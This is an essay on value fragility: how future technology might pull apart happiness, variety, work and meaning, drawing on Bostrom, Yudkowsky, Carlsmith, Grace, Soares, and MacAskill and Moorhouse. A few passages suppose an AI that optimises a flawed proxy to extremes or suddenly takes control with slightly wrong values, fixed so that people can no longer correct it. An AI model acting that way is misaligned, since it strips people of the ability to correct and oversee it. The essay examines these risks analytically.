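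The divergence between happiness and variety depends on future technology more clearly than any other discussed here. Parents can't choose to have identical children, and even identical twins lead different lives. People who value happiness and people who value variety have little to disagree about until someone can manufacture lives.

### Deep Utopia

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. Losing paid work would be the milder change, because people could still cook, exercise, study and bring up their children. But Bostrom also imagines technology that would make these efforts unnecessary, though still possible, such as a drug that replaces exercise, a device that installs a language in the brain, and a robot that is a better parent than any human.

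Many activities are already like this. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, use clubs to get the ball into the hole when they could carry it there. Chess computers have been better than the world champion since the late 1990s, yet Chess.com has more than 200 million registered members. But Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, retired in 2019 and said that AI could not be beaten even if he became the best player in the world.

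Bostrom thinks people in a solved world could still have pleasure, rich experiences such as beauty and understanding, activities they enjoy for their own sake, and goals they set themselves, as in games. They would also have purposes that come from other people and from tradition. If a grandmother wants a scarf that her grandson has knitted himself, no machine can make it for him. Such purposes would end only if people stopped wanting things from one another. That could happen in Bostrom's world, where people might be able to edit their own wants, and the grandmother could take a pill that made her just as happy with a scarf from a factory.

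The best-known study of a community that suddenly lost its work is discouraging. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues visited Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time than before but borrowed about half as many library books. They were also very poor, so it is hard to blame idleness alone.

Lottery winners have both time and money. In Sweden, David Cesarini and colleagues found that winners cut back on work only modestly, with annual earnings falling by about 1 per cent of the prize. In a related study, winners of large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives for over a decade. But a nurse who wins can keep working in a hospital that needs nurses. The rich have always been able to have an income without working, and almost anyone can still be useful to others. A world in which nobody's help was needed would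 be new, and we can learn little about it from Marienthal or the lottery studies.

### The value fragility debate

Each of these futures is very good in some respects but lacks something that many people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that getting human values slightly wrong would normally lead to this kind of result. It claims that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless its goals are derived reliably and in detail from human morality.

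Yudkowsky gives examples of minds that have nearly all of our values:

- A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that values feelings but not what they are about feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and does neither.
- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

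The second of these is Nozick's experience machine again. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would harm the future most.

These examples show that leaving out one value can be ruinous, but not that every small error is. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs a more general argument from extremal Goodhart. According to this argument, two sets of values may agree about the ordinary options within people's reach, but an extreme optimiser searches a vastly larger space, where they no longer agree. The best option by the slightly wrong values would then be no better, by the right ones, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing.

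Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, since someone would still have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also notes that it applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would happily accept experience machines or endlessly repeated bliss. If small differences in values ruin everything, these friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky as a misaligned AI would be, and two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure are dangerous to each other. Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown that people would agree if they thought for long enough.

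Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, objects that Yudkowsky's examples describe the mistakes people make when they write a definition by hand. Someone who tried to define a human face in words might forget to mention nostrils. A system that learns from many pictures of faces doesn't make that kind of mistake and draws convincing faces. In the same way, a system that learned what a good life is might get it imperfectly right without leaving out anything as large as consciousness.

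Nate Soares replied that the relevant test is the image that the system scores as most face-like. A system that draws typical faces stays close to its examples, but one that searches for the highest score may find a meaningless pattern that its face detector happens to score highly. Grace's point is therefore stronger for AI systems that imitate good behaviour than for those that search hard for the highest-scoring outcome.

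Even a hard search is safe if the proxy's errors are small for every possible state. If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε, the state with the highest proxy score has a true value at most 2ε below the best possible, because the proxy can overrate that state by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. For example, if values run from 0 to 100 and the proxy is never more than 3 points out, the chosen state is within 6 points of the best possible. The danger comes from a proxy that is accurate about familiar states but wildly wrong about some unfamiliar one, as in the formal results of Cross and colleagues.

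### How extreme the optimisation must be

Carlsmith has since tried to separate the questions that people combine under the name "value fragility". One is whether two people would end up with the same values after long reflection. Another is whether slightly different values lead to very different worlds. Either question could have a reassuring answer even if the other does not. He leaves open how extreme the optimisation has to be before small differences in values matter.

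Very different values lead to different actions even with ordinary capabilities. Someone who wants paperclips and someone who wants a good human life will use the same factory differently. But total and average utilitarians mostly give to the same charities, and an AI system with a slightly mistaken idea of honesty might behave well across a wide range of tasks. When values are this close, they probably lead to very different actions only after a search through unusual options, and nobody knows how unusual those options must be. Gao and colleagues measured the point at which further optimisation made a chatbot's answers worse, but only for one narrow task.

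Advanced AI may also not optimise to an extreme. An agent might get nearly all of what it wants from a small amount of resources, and so have little reason to take the rest. It might also care, at least a little, about other people getting what they want. Even slight concern could make a large difference when resources are plentiful, because the agent would need to give up only a small share to leave others a good life. Carlsmith is less sure that a world with many powerful agents would be safer than a world with one, since they might divide the universe and each optimise their own share.

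Grace adds that the danger from AI depends largely on how quickly it gains control. Companies and governments already pursue goals that differ from the public's, and laws, elections and social pressure keep correcting them. An AI system with slightly wrong values would be far less dangerous if people could keep correcting it than if it suddenly took control with its values fixed.

### No Easy Eutopia and its critics

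Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, asks how close people would get to the best possible future if nobody deliberately aimed for it. They picture a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who live at peace on an unspoilt Earth or beyond it. They argue that even this could fall far short of the best possible future. It might be far too small, treat digital minds wrongly, or rest on a mistaken view of wellbeing, and its inhabitants might never notice.

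They measure value with gambles. If an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, then that utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. They instinctively have a strong preference for the utopia, but conclude that this instinct is mistaken.

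One of their reasons is that value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a very low score on one makes the overall value low even if the others are high. Their toy model multiplies five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future better than 99.9 per cent of the others scores about 0.48, while one better than 75 per cent scores 0.034, or 7 per cent as much.

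The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. If all five scores were always equal to each other, the average product would be one-sixth, more than five times as high, even though no factor's average score had risen. Moorhouse makes this point more generally in the discussion under the summary. So if value is a product, it matters a great deal whether the things people value continue to vary together.

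Their other argument is about how value grows with resources. If twice the resources can produce twice the value, a wonderful civilisation that fills only our galaxy achieves about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because people could eventually reach some 20 billion galaxies. Putting a limit on value avoids this result. But suppose that good and bad things have separate limits of the same size, and that one happy solar system gets halfway to the limit on good. If just one part in 10²² of a civilisation spread over 10²² stars went badly, that would be a whole solar system of suffering, and the civilisation would lose over half its value.

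*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model's factors, which lie between 0 and 1, leave out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one full of mistreated digital minds. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that if value is so fragile, fixing one factor achieves little, because people will still get many others wrong. MacAskill replies that this is true if there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five.

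In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse concedes that it can be misleading to measure everything against the best possible future. A world that achieves a hundred-thousandth of what is possible could still be far better than today's, with real joy and freedom for its inhabitants, even though that fraction makes it sound barren. The essay's common-sense utopia still combines happiness, freedom, peace and nature. It falls short mainly by the standards of particular moral theories, so it is better evidence that those theories would disagree than that ordinary goods would stop occurring together at higher capability levels.

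### A difference of degree or of kind

Future technologies may separate human values in the same way as past ones, only further. If so, the history of contraception, food and social media is a useful guide to them. This view has good support, because people already use opioids for pleasure, breed animals on farms and put effort that nobody needs into chess. Perfect pleasure, minds made to order and the end of necessary work would extend these practices.

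Future separations between human values might instead differ in kind. Past separations stayed partial because of limits set by bodies, scarcity and the need for other people's consent, and those limits would be gone. The argument is strongest for bodies. Tolerance, fullness and the need for sleep have limited every pleasure so far, but a digital mind, or a person with a suitably altered brain, need not have these limits.

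Scarcity is a weaker reason, because it has made values compete as well as kept them aligned. The time it took to cook once kept people from overeating, so abundance made it easier to pursue taste at the expense of health. But in Neth's model of happiness and beauty, the two goods start to compete only when the spare budget runs out, and a rich enough society can neglect one and still be better off than before. Scarcity also might not end, since even 20 billion galaxies would be too few for someone who wants as many happy minds as possible.

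Greater capability doesn't by itself remove the need for consent. The German patient's doctors could have turned up the voltage but chose not to. To get past such refusals, someone would need either enough power to ignore them or the ability, which would be new, to create minds that always agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people could also engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that they were highly satisfied with mediocre lives.

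These capabilities would make separated goods much harder to rejoin. People have usually rejoined them because someone was unhappy with the result. Dieters bought appetite drugs because they disliked their cravings, and parents signed pledges about phones because they worried about their children. A person in a perfect experience machine would have nothing to complain about, and neither would a mind designed to be content. Anyone who wanted to keep pleasure and reality together would have to act before the machine was in use, or from outside it.

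People can act in advance, as did the students who refused Nozick's experience machine and the social media users who set their own limits. In Nozick's thought experiment, users can leave the machine every two years. A law could require the same of a real machine, but someone with ten minutes to decide after two perfect years inside might not choose carefully.
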